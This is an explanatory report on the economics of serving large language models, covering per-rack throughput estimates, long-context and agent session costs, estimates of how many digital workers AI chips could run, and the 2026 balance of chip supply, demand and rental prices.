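To account for the inefficiency of real machines, Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design as K2.6. The runs came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips with current serving software. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their advertised bandwidth, and each token took an extra 5 milliseconds.

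Epoch AI's article gives the rack's throughput before these corrections as 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another. At 65 percent efficiency, these become 397,000 and 416,000, both close to the article's final figure of about 400,000. One rack could then write answers for about 11,400 users at once at 35 tokens per second each, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest acceptable speed.

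Epoch AI's estimate is probably too high for the software available at the time. Before calibration, its model overestimated the measured results fivefold on average. The error was smaller at high throughput, but the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack. The highest throughput that SemiAnalysis reports for Kimi K2.5 on this type of rack, with the same input and output lengths, is 12,587 tokens per second per chip. SemiAnalysis gives costs per million total tokens, which indicates that the throughput includes input tokens. One token in nine is output, so a full rack at that rate would generate about 100,000 output tokens per second, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate.

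Better software could close some of the gap. SemiAnalysis recorded a 7.7-fold rise in throughput for Kimi K2.5 on AMD's MI355X chip within 25 days, after programmers fixed a fault in vLLM.

SemiAnalysis's measurements also show how much users pay for speed. The first three columns below give its results for the trillion-weight Kimi models on the GB200 rack. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that one token in nine is output.

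| Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second per chip | Cost per million total tokens | Users writing at once on 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,980 | $0.06 | about 1,120 |
| 103 | 1,545 | $0.33 | about 120 |
| 141 | 733 | $0.70 | about 42 |

Answers that arrive 2.2 times as fast cost 12 times as much, because the rack serves so few people at that speed. Whether the extra speed is worth the price depends on the use. A company that summarises a million documents overnight can use the largest batches, while a programmer who waits for every answer may pay more for speed. Erdil found that the speeds and prices providers offered in 2024 made sense if the value of a token to customers rose with about the cube of its speed. Such a customer would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed, and just under 11 times as much for 2.2 times the speed. At 12 times the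 price, the fastest setting in the table would be slightly too expensive.

### Why long sessions cost more per token

Batching lets many users share each read of the weights, but every user has a separate KV cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the part of decode that uses the cache stays memory-bound at any batch size. For Mistral Large 2, an older model with 123 billion weights, Erdil calculates that each token of text adds 360 kilobytes to the cache. If each user has 100,000 tokens of text, the chips have to read 36 gigabytes per user for every new token, and with more than seven users, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights. At $2 an hour for an H100, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million output tokens.

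Some newer models store the cache in a compressed form, which needs less reading but more arithmetic. Kimi K2.6 does this, as does DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model whose cache takes about 60 kilobytes per token. Erdil finds that such models often become compute-bound rather than memory-bound once the text is longer than about 10,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimates that their output on the same chips still falls to less than a third when inputs grow from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, and to a fortieth of the 8,000-token level at 128,000.

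Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SnowballCost*, measured how the cost grows within a single answer. They made a 7-billion-weight model write answers of up to a million tokens on four NVIDIA A800 chips. For one request running alone, the decode time followed

T = cL + dL²

where L is the number of output tokens, c is 5.70 milliseconds and d is 5.65 billionths of a second. The first term covers reading the weights and a fixed overhead for each token. The second covers reading the cache, which gets longer with every token written. It makes up about 12 percent of the time for an answer of 131,000 tokens and half of it for one of a million. By the end of the million-token answer, each token takes three times as long as at the start. The whole answer took 1.80 times as long as an estimate scaled up from the 131,000-token answer.

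Batching also raises throughput less when answers are long. Serving 64 requests at once produced 42 times the throughput of serving one when answers were 2,000 tokens long, but only 22.5 times when they were 32,000 tokens long. The same four chips generated 7,380 tokens per second with the shorter answers and 3,842 with the longer ones, so each token of the longer answers took almost twice as much chip time.

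A provider that charges a fixed price per token can lose money on a very long answer. Suppose the price of one token pays for 10 milliseconds on the four chips, and the request runs alone. The answer becomes unprofitable after (10 − 5.70) milliseconds divided by d, or about 760,000 tokens, by Feng and colleagues' formula. In another test, they sent 1,000 requests at once to a 72-billion-weight model on eight chips and made 11 of the answers extremely long. The ordinary requests finished in 105 seconds. The 11 long ones occupied the machine for about three hours, and its output fell from 3,700 tokens per second to 130. An operator could limit the loss by adding new requests to the batch if memory remained for them.

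An AI agent usually works in many short steps, such as reading a file, running a program and looking at the result, and the model receives the whole history again at each step. As *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out, total input therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent sends the model 110,000 tokens over 10 steps and 10.1 million over 100.

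*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In the median step, the model reread 119,000 tokens of history, received 875 new tokens and wrote 214. Servers usually keep the KV cache between steps so they don't repeat the prefill for the history, and providers charge about a tenth of the normal input price for the reused tokens. Even with this discount, rereading the history made up 59.5 percent of the cost at list prices, while writing made up only 11.2 percent.

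Feng and colleagues' formula for batches gives a rough estimate of how much such a history slows the machine. With 2,000 tokens of text in each of 32 sessions, their four chips would generate about 4,400 tokens per second. With 119,000 in each, they would generate about 840, so each token would take about five times as much machine time. Commercial services seem to slow down less. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex's median speed was about 43 tokens per second with 12,000 to 23,000 tokens of input and about 29 with 185,000. Claude's stayed between 50 and 54 at most input lengths and fell to about 43 near 740,000. Speeds varied widely at every length, so load and model version probably also affected them.

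Waiting for the developer took up 92 percent of the total time in these sessions. An idle session needs no arithmetic or bandwidth, but its cache fills memory that other sessions could use. Servers therefore delete caches after a while, and if the developer comes back later, the model has to process the whole history again. The servers still had 95.7 percent of input tokens in their caches when they needed them, but histories are so long that reprocessing the missing parts took 3.8 times as many prefill tokens as the new input from developers and tools did.

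## How many workers' worth of AI the chips can run

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, but one instance of it runs on a few dozen at most. A developer that has just finished training therefore has enough chips to run a great many sessions of the new model. Several well-known forecasts use this fact to estimate how many people's work those sessions could match. Calculating the number of sessions is fairly easy, but converting it into a number of people is much harder. Estimates for OpenAI alone in 2025 range from about 100,000 to 80 million people, depending on how much computing counts as one person's working day.

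### From training to sessions

Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. For each of these tokens, the chips do about 2N operations to predict it and about 4N more to work out how to adjust the weights. To write a token, the model only has to make the prediction, which takes 2N. The computing that trained the model could therefore produce

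6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens of output. If training took t seconds, the same chips could write 3D/t tokens per second. N cancels out, because a larger model needs more operations for each output token but also needed more chips to train it in the same time.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. In the next 100 days, the same chips could generate 90 trillion tokens, or about 10 million per second. That is enough to run about 200,000 sessions at once at 50 tokens per second each.

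*Counting AGIs* reconstructs an early calculation of this kind for GPT-4 by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. He assumed 3 × 10²⁵ training operations over 115 days and 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The training chips could then write 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. Davidson expected the next model to have ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text. Training it would take 100 times as much computing, but the number of copies would grow only tenfold, to 3 million, because it depends only on the number of training tokens.

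Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the idea famous in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that by about 2027 the computing power used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He based the speed on AI systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He noted that the slowdown from larger models had been roughly cancelled out by better chips.

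### What the calculation leaves out

Chips do less useful arithmetic per second when serving users than when training models. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that an AI company's chips run at 30 to 40 percent of their advertised speed in general, but at 10 percent when serving. If training ran at 40 percent and serving at 10, the 200,000 sessions in the example would fall to 50,000. Using less precise numbers for serving than for training would recover some of the lost sessions.

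Servers also have to process what agents read. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes figures from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 in an average eight-hour run, or 58 tokens read for each one written. If 95.7 percent of the input were already cached, as in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, servers would still have to process about 2.5 input tokens for every output token.

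Reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and strengthens whatever earned a high score, uses computing that 6ND doesn't count. Dean estimated that 40 percent of OpenAI's training computing in 2024 went to this and other work after the first phase of training, and forecast that this share would reach 95 percent by late 2027. A developer that uses as much computing in the later phase as in the first needs twice the chips or twice the time. With twice the chips, the example would give 400,000 sessions instead of 200,000. But *Counting AGIs* points out that a model may have to write out a lot of reasoning to reach human-level results. Each task would then take more tokens, so the same chips would complete fewer tasks.

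The developer also needs chips for other work, including training its next model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* calls it "irregular" to assume that a company would train a digital researcher on a cluster and then fill the same cluster with millions of copies. The copies would also need chips for their experiments. But a single training run may use only a small part of a company's chips. If it used a tenth, all the company's chips together could run ten times as many sessions as the formula gives.

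### From tokens to workers

A digital worker is the amount of inference needed to match what one person does in a working day, on tasks the model can do. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million, with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

For this estimate, Epoch AI first worked out how many tokens GPT-5 could generate in a day. OpenAI was using chips equivalent to about 480,000 H100s for inference, which was 44 percent of its total. At 5 to 30 percent of their advertised speed, these could do around 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so the chips could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on usage, gave a similar figure of 20 trillion. It assumed 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a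 quarter more for other companies' use of the model. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

The harder step was to decide how many tokens make a working day:

| Method | Assumption | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | A person thinks 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours | 80 million |
| Length of task | GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour | 2.4 to 24 million |
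| Brain computing | Matching one brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second | about 100,000 |

The task figures came from tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. The 7 million estimate combines the first two methods. The article includes the brain method for comparison because earlier forecasters used it. The article says this method gives about 500 times fewer workers than its own estimate, but its figures work out at 70 times fewer.

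Most of the spread comes from this conversion. The number of tokens GPT-5 could write is uncertain by a factor of about ten, but estimates of how many tokens equal a day's work differ by a factor of 33, from 240,000 based on thinking speed to 8 million based on the most demanding METR tasks. The brain method differs even more, because it allows each worker 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, 600 to 3,600 times as many as GPT-5 needs to write 240,000 tokens.

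None of these methods measures how much work gets done. GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a human translator would think while translating it, so a count based on human thinking speed would be too low. An agent that spends hours trying to fix a program may use many times more tokens than a programmer would think while fixing it, so the same count could be too high. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests tracking whether average use stays between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens per human working day. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would amount to 9.5 million workers at 2 million tokens per working day, but fewer than one million workers at 20 million.

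### Newer and wider estimates

OpenAI now has many more chips than in that estimate. It had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to later figures from Epoch AI. If half of them served users, and a day's work took as much computing as before, the estimate would rise from 7 million workers to nearly 13 million.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the world's chips could run only 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026. It assumed the equivalent of 6 million H200 chips, with 60 percent of them used for inference and every eight of those running 15 workers. Two other calculations gave about 8 million, based on AI companies' revenue, and about 15 million, based on the available electricity.

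The result is low mainly because each of these workers writes 100 tokens per second for eight hours a day, or 2.9 million tokens. That is 12 times the 240,000 tokens a day in Epoch AI's thinking-speed method. At 240,000 tokens per worker, the same total output would be enough for about 80 million workers. The speed also matters because fast answers need small batches. At about 100 tokens per second, the rack in SemiAnalysis's tests could serve about 13 users for every eight chips, which is close to 01.me's assumption.

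Milkweed estimated the number of workers from prices. Work that would have taken a person about 13 hours cost about $80 in model use, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. At Amazon's rates, $6 would pay for half an hour on an H100, so one H100 could do the work of two people. NVIDIA's chips at the end of 2024, equivalent to 4 million H100s, could then do the work of 8 million people, less than 1 percent of the world's knowledge workers. But at $2 an hour, the rental price in Erdil's examples, $6 would pay for three hours on an H100, and the estimate would fall to 1.3 million people.

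The most recent estimate is much larger, partly because it is a projection. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied this by the number of agent sessions each chip can run. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the full report estimates that the chips could run 33 to 171 million sessions of the most capable models at once. An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, so these sessions would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time workers. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers.

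Li and Bye count the hours that AI sessions run, regardless of what the sessions achieve. Their totals also assume that all the chips run agents around the clock. Elsewhere, they use 20 percent as the share of computing that earns revenue. If only that share of the chips ran agents around the clock, the range for the most capable models would be 28 to 140 million workers.

### A million fast copies

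Dean wrote *Compute Forecast* as a supplement to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. In the summary, he predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 percent of its computing power. His detailed table gives a lower estimate of 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens per second.

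The company could also choose to run fewer, faster copies. Dean calculated the tradeoff for 1,000 units of an inference chip that he expected AI companies to design on their own, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. With large batches, the chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If each instance were spread over ten chips and served only ten sessions, the chips could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The fast copies would produce a fifteenth as many tokens in total, but each could do in a day what would take a slow copy a month.

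The 600,000 copies in Dean's table would write about 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 in 2025. The forecast therefore depends much less on the number of tokens than on how useful each one is. Dean assumed a model equivalent to one that uses 2 trillion parameters for every token, so each token would take roughly 7 to 40 times as much computing as one of GPT-5's. He also assumed the model would be far more capable than any human researcher.

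The chip forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected the leading company to have an average of a million H100-equivalents during 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's total grew from 386,000 to 1.74 million over the year. Dean forecast an average of 15 million for the last quarter of 2027. The forecast of what the copies could do is much less certain, because it relies on the scenario's assumption that AI research would speed up enormously in 2027. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that when they published the scenario, 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates had been somewhat later.

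### Increasing returns from training once

An AI developer pays to train a model only once, no matter how many sessions of the model it runs afterwards. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the computing power can more than double the output.

The argument relies on a trade-off between training and inference. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, so that it performs as well as a larger one and costs less to run. It can also save on training and let the model reason for longer or try each problem several times. Suppose that multiplying the training computing T by ten lets the developer divide the inference computing I by 10ᶜ and still get the same output. Suppose also that running twice as many sessions gives twice the output. Then

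output ∝ I × Tᶜ

Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, though with much uncertainty. Its example uses that value:

| Model | Training operations | Inference operations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1 |
| B | 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

Model B is the same as model A but runs twice as many sessions. Model C gets the same gain from better training and uses no more inference than A. Model D does both, so it produces four times as much as A with twice the total computing. In general, doubling both kinds of computing multiplies output by 2¹⁺ᶜ. If c were 0.5, output would be multiplied by about 2.8 instead of 4.

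The trade-off usually works over only a few orders of magnitude. Eventually more training stops helping with a task, and after that only the number of sessions can grow. The example also assumes constant prices, although four times as many translations might sell for less each. Within these limits, the effect could be very strong if AI could manufacture its own chips. In Epoch AI's simplest model, where all output goes into making more chips and none wear out, the growth rate rises with the number of chips.

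### From sessions to finished work

Twice as many sessions do twice as much work if the tasks are separate, such as translating a million unrelated invoices. But many jobs include something the model can't do. If AI does 80 percent of a project almost instantly and a person still has to do the other 20 percent, the project goes at most five times as fast, however many digital workers are available. AI research is still such a job. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered "not yet" when asked whether AI could automate it.

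Even on suitable tasks, agents fail more often on longer ones. *Agent economics* models this with a half-life, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and estimates it at 2.5 to 5 hours for leading models on software tasks. An agent with a four-hour half-life would complete an eight-hour task 25 percent of the time and need four attempts on average. With a 16-hour half-life, it would succeed 71 percent of the time and need 1.4 attempts. The same chips can therefore finish more work as models improve, without running more sessions. The calculation assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

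A company could have several sessions check each other, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five sessions is wrong 10 percent of the time and the company accepts the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time. Trammell (2026) similarly argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says they are much less varied today.

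Some work also has to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. AI experiments are also limited in this way, because many of their calculations need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner.

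Research can also run short of computing for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a standard economic formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. Give them equal weight, with L for the number of researchers and K for the computing they use in experiments, both relative to today. The speed of progress is then

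speed = (½Lᵖ + ½Kᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = −0.2, the first term approaches zero as L grows, so if K stays at 1, speed cannot exceed 2⁵ = 32 times today's. Forethought puts the limit at about 30. That would still be a large acceleration, but a company with a billion AI researchers would be only slightly faster than one with a hundred million.

AI teams have some advantages in dividing up work. New sessions can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and results, all without years of education. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, but he thinks that number will still be limited at any given time. He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

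People also need time to give instructions and check results. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, the agent spent most of the time waiting for its developer. During such waits, the chips can serve someone else, but the developer's project doesn't move forward. If checking one digital worker's daily output takes half an hour, a person working eight hours can supervise 16 of them, and OpenAI's estimated 7 million would need about 440,000 supervisors. If checking takes two hours, they would need 1.75 million.

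## How fast serving capacity grows, and whether demand outruns it

The world's capacity to run AI models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that models process has been growing about tenfold. If both trends continued, demand would eventually exceed capacity. For most of 2026, companies that wanted to rent chips already had trouble finding any. In November some rents began to fall, and investors started to worry about a glut.

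### World supply in tokens

By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold about 48,000 racks of its Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 chips. Epoch AI extended its estimate for one rack to all of them, assuming that every rack runs Kimi K2.6 and every answer is 1,000 tokens long. The last column below shows the total after one year of 3.4-fold growth.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, end of 2025 | Output tokens per second, end of 2026 |
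|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 68 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 20 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 1.7 billion |

Even the lowest figure for 2025 would give everyone on Earth about 150,000 tokens a month, and the highest would give them 7 million.

These totals could be too high or too low. They assume that each rack's throughput is about four times the best rate SemiAnalysis has measured, and that none of the chips are training models. But they also leave out the other 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. If those chips served models equally well, and half of all chips did inference, the 20 billion would become 25 billion, or about 6 billion at SemiAnalysis's measured rate.

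The total arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips grows 3.4-fold a year, and their total memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold. In the long run, serving capacity can grow only as fast as the slower-growing of the two.

Spending may not keep up with that rate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the largest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and a dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power each year, so each year's purchases are about 2.2 times as large as the last. By the end of 2025, the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, about 13 million of them that year, which tripled the total. Buying 2.2 times as many in 2026 would bring the total to about 49 million, or about 2.5 times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI expected the total to roughly triple again in 2026.

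### When demand would catch up

If supply is S and grows by a factor of g each year, and demand is D and grows by a factor of h, they meet after

t = ln(S/D) / ln(h/g) years

With demand at a quarter of supply, h = 10 and g = 3.4, this gives ln 4 / ln 2.94, or 1.29 years, about 15 months. The result depends heavily on both the starting point and the growth of demand:

| Demand today as a share of supply | Demand grows 10-fold a year | 6-fold | 4-fold |
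|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 15 months | 4.3 years |
| 25% | 15 months | 2.4 years | 8.5 years |
| 2.8% | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 22 years |

The starting level of demand is uncertain because nobody publishes a count of the tokens that users want. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Exponential View, a research newsletter, that all providers together were processing 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. That figure includes input tokens, while the 20 billion per second in the supply table is output only. If one token in nine is output, as in the 8,000-token requests, providers were generating about 560 million output tokens per second, or 2.8 percent of supply.

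Epoch AI also estimated how much software engineers alone might use. Some engineers at Apple may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly 1 million output tokens per employee per day. About 14 million engineers worldwide use AI daily. If they all used tokens at the Meta or Apple rate, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, the Blackwell chips of late 2025 could supply 500 million per second.

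The tenfold growth rate that Google and Exponential View report is for tokens processed, so it leaves out requests that users couldn't afford or that providers turned away. It also counts a token from a small model summarising search results the same as one from a model with a trillion weights, and it includes the history that coding agents reread at every step.

A more basic problem with using tokens processed to measure demand is that models can't process more tokens than the chips can handle. If usage rose tenfold while the chips' capacity for a given model rose 3.4-fold, the remaining factor of 2.9 must have come from smaller models, better software or chips that had previously been idle or doing other work. Some of that growth may therefore have resulted from falling costs, and might not have happened at a fixed model size and price. Demand probably grew faster than supply in early 2026,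 but these figures can't show when a shortage would begin.

### The leading labs' share

A company can run out of AI chips even if the world has plenty. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. Even with xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta included, the total was probably less than half. Smaller developers, companies serving open-weight models, and systems that choose posts and advertisements used much of the rest.

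The leading labs can therefore grow faster than the world's supply of computing power by renting a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's total and kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew threefold a year, they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five.

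Once the labs had no more share to gain, they could grow only about as fast as the industry produces chips. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world economy. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double this spending every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

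### From silicon to a working rack

Several industries are involved in building new serving capacity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, prints the processors on silicon wafers, which takes months. A new factory takes years to build. Memory makers produce stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging plants mount these next to the processors on a shared base. Server makers then assemble the racks.

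In early 2026, wafers and memory were in the shortest supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* lists TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, HBM and the more ordinary DRAM and NAND memory as scarce, but not packaging. The strain was clearest in memory, where contract prices for two common types of DRAM were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their own prices by much more than the extra cost of parts, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations as a result.

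Installing chips is relatively quick if a building is ready. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to get new hardware into service in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Even so, supply is growing so fast that a delay of a few months noticeably reduces the share of chips in use. Epoch AI calculates that a delay of one quarter between sale and use would have left 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents working at the end of 2025, and a delay of two quarters only 12 million.

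Data centres take a year or two to build and also need electricity. A 100-megawatt site holds about 48,000 GB300 chips, according to SemiAnalysis, so a gigawatt supports about 480,000. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Many companies want power at the same time, and SemiAnalysis found that prices for gas turbines and data-centre space were rising along with chip prices.

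Buildings and power could become the tightest limit on serving capacity once chip production catches up, because chips add no capacity until they are installed in a powered building. In June 2026 JPMorgan estimated that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report, describes a worry that future shipments may exceed what data centres can install.

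Companies also have to pay for new capacity before it earns any revenue. AI investment already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips, rely heavily on debt. They can borrow more easily if an AI lab has signed a five-year lease, because the lender knows where the repayments will come from. NVIDIA has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers, according to 中财网. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reported in October 2026 that investors were worried about how much debt neoclouds had taken on.

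### Why companies do not simply buy more

An AI company has to order capacity a year or two before it knows how much its customers will want. If it orders enough for tenfold growth and demand grows only sixfold, 40 percent of the capacity is idle, and paying for it can bankrupt the company. If it orders enough for sixfold growth and demand grows tenfold, it has to turn away 40 percent of the demand, which loses sales but is less likely to bankrupt it.

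In February 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if Amodei expected his "country of geniuses" within a few years. Amodei said he was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how soon it would bring in revenue. He said it might take one or two years after such a system existed, or possibly as many as five, because adoption and drug trials would take time.

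Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that growth rate it would reach $100 billion by the end of the year and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Amodei said that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and its revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He said that being wrong by a year, or growing fivefold instead of tenfold, would be enough to bankrupt the company. He had therefore bought enough computing for strong growth but not for another full tenfold increase.

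Amodei used a simplified company to show how much depends on the demand forecast. The company spends $100 billion a year on computing and expects to use half to serve customers and half for research. Each dollar of serving capacity that customers use brings in $3. The first and last rows below apply the same assumptions to lower and higher demand.

| Computing needed to serve customers | Revenue | Profit | Computing left for research |
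|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $60 billion | −$40 billion | $80 billion |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $80 billion | $240 billion | $140 billion | $20 billion |

If demand is low, the company loses money but has plenty of chips for research. If demand is high, it makes a large profit but has few chips left to train its next model. Amodei called this a "hellish demand prediction problem".

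Even with no risk of bankruptcy, a company would choose to run short some of the time. Economists call this choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. With Amodei's figures, an extra dollar of serving capacity gains $2 if customers use it and loses $1 if they don't. To earn the highest average profit, the company should buy capacity until the chance of running short falls to one in three. The risk of bankruptcy is a reason to buy less.

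The company has reason to buy more chips if it can sublet the ones it doesn't use. If subletting recovered half their cost, the company would lose only 50 cents on each dollar of unused capacity, and it should buy enough to run short only one time in five. But subletting works best when other companies are short of chips. If demand is lower than expected across the industry, many companies will be trying to sublet at once.

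Patel objected that a true country of geniuses would be worth buying at almost any scale, since it could start its own companies or work on better AI. Amodei replied that the industry couldn't produce that much computing anyway. It was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, and he expected this to roughly triple each year. He also thought the extra research from spending $1 trillion instead of $300 billion wouldn't justify the risk. They disagree partly about what the AI could do without customers. If it could use all its computing profitably on its own, slow adoption by other firms would matter much less.

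Amodei's purchases soon looked too small. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Growth at that pace for a full year would be about 80-fold. The company limited some use at peak times, and in April it signed deals for more chips with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. It later agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Both belonged to xAI, by then part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025. Amodei's caution had protected the company from bankruptcy, but it may have paid a large premium for the chips it lacked.

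### Chip rents in 2026

Rents for the H100 and H200, NVIDIA's previous generation of chips, rose as the faster Blackwell chips arrived, although until late 2025 most of the industry had expected them to fall. In SemiAnalysis's survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Coding agents, image and video generators and popular open-weight models had all increased demand.

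Chips were hard to find by then. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for a group of 64. Some customers competed to pay Amazon $14 an hour for each B200, a Blackwell chip. Other companies had already reserved all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Tenants were subletting parts of their clusters during the shortage as well as after it.

Advertised prices can hide such a shortage. Providers often leave the price of on-demand chips unchanged for months, so the chips run out before the price changes. SemiAnalysis therefore treats the share of these chips in use as a better sign of demand than their price. Most of the business is in longer contracts with privately negotiated prices.

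The shortage continued into the autumn. In November, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that companies leasing chips and reselling their output were finding it harder to get enough capacity. That same month, the technology news site InfoQ reported that Amazon had largely sold out its capacity through 2027.

On 24 November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that rental prices for AI chips were starting to fall. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), gives the details. SpaceX had cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 per chip an hour to $10–12, about what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic had reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants from early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. Ornn, which tracks actual rental deals,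 had recorded a 24 percent fall in the price of the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, since mid-October. The H200's price had fallen 16 percent and the B200's about 9 percent since early November.

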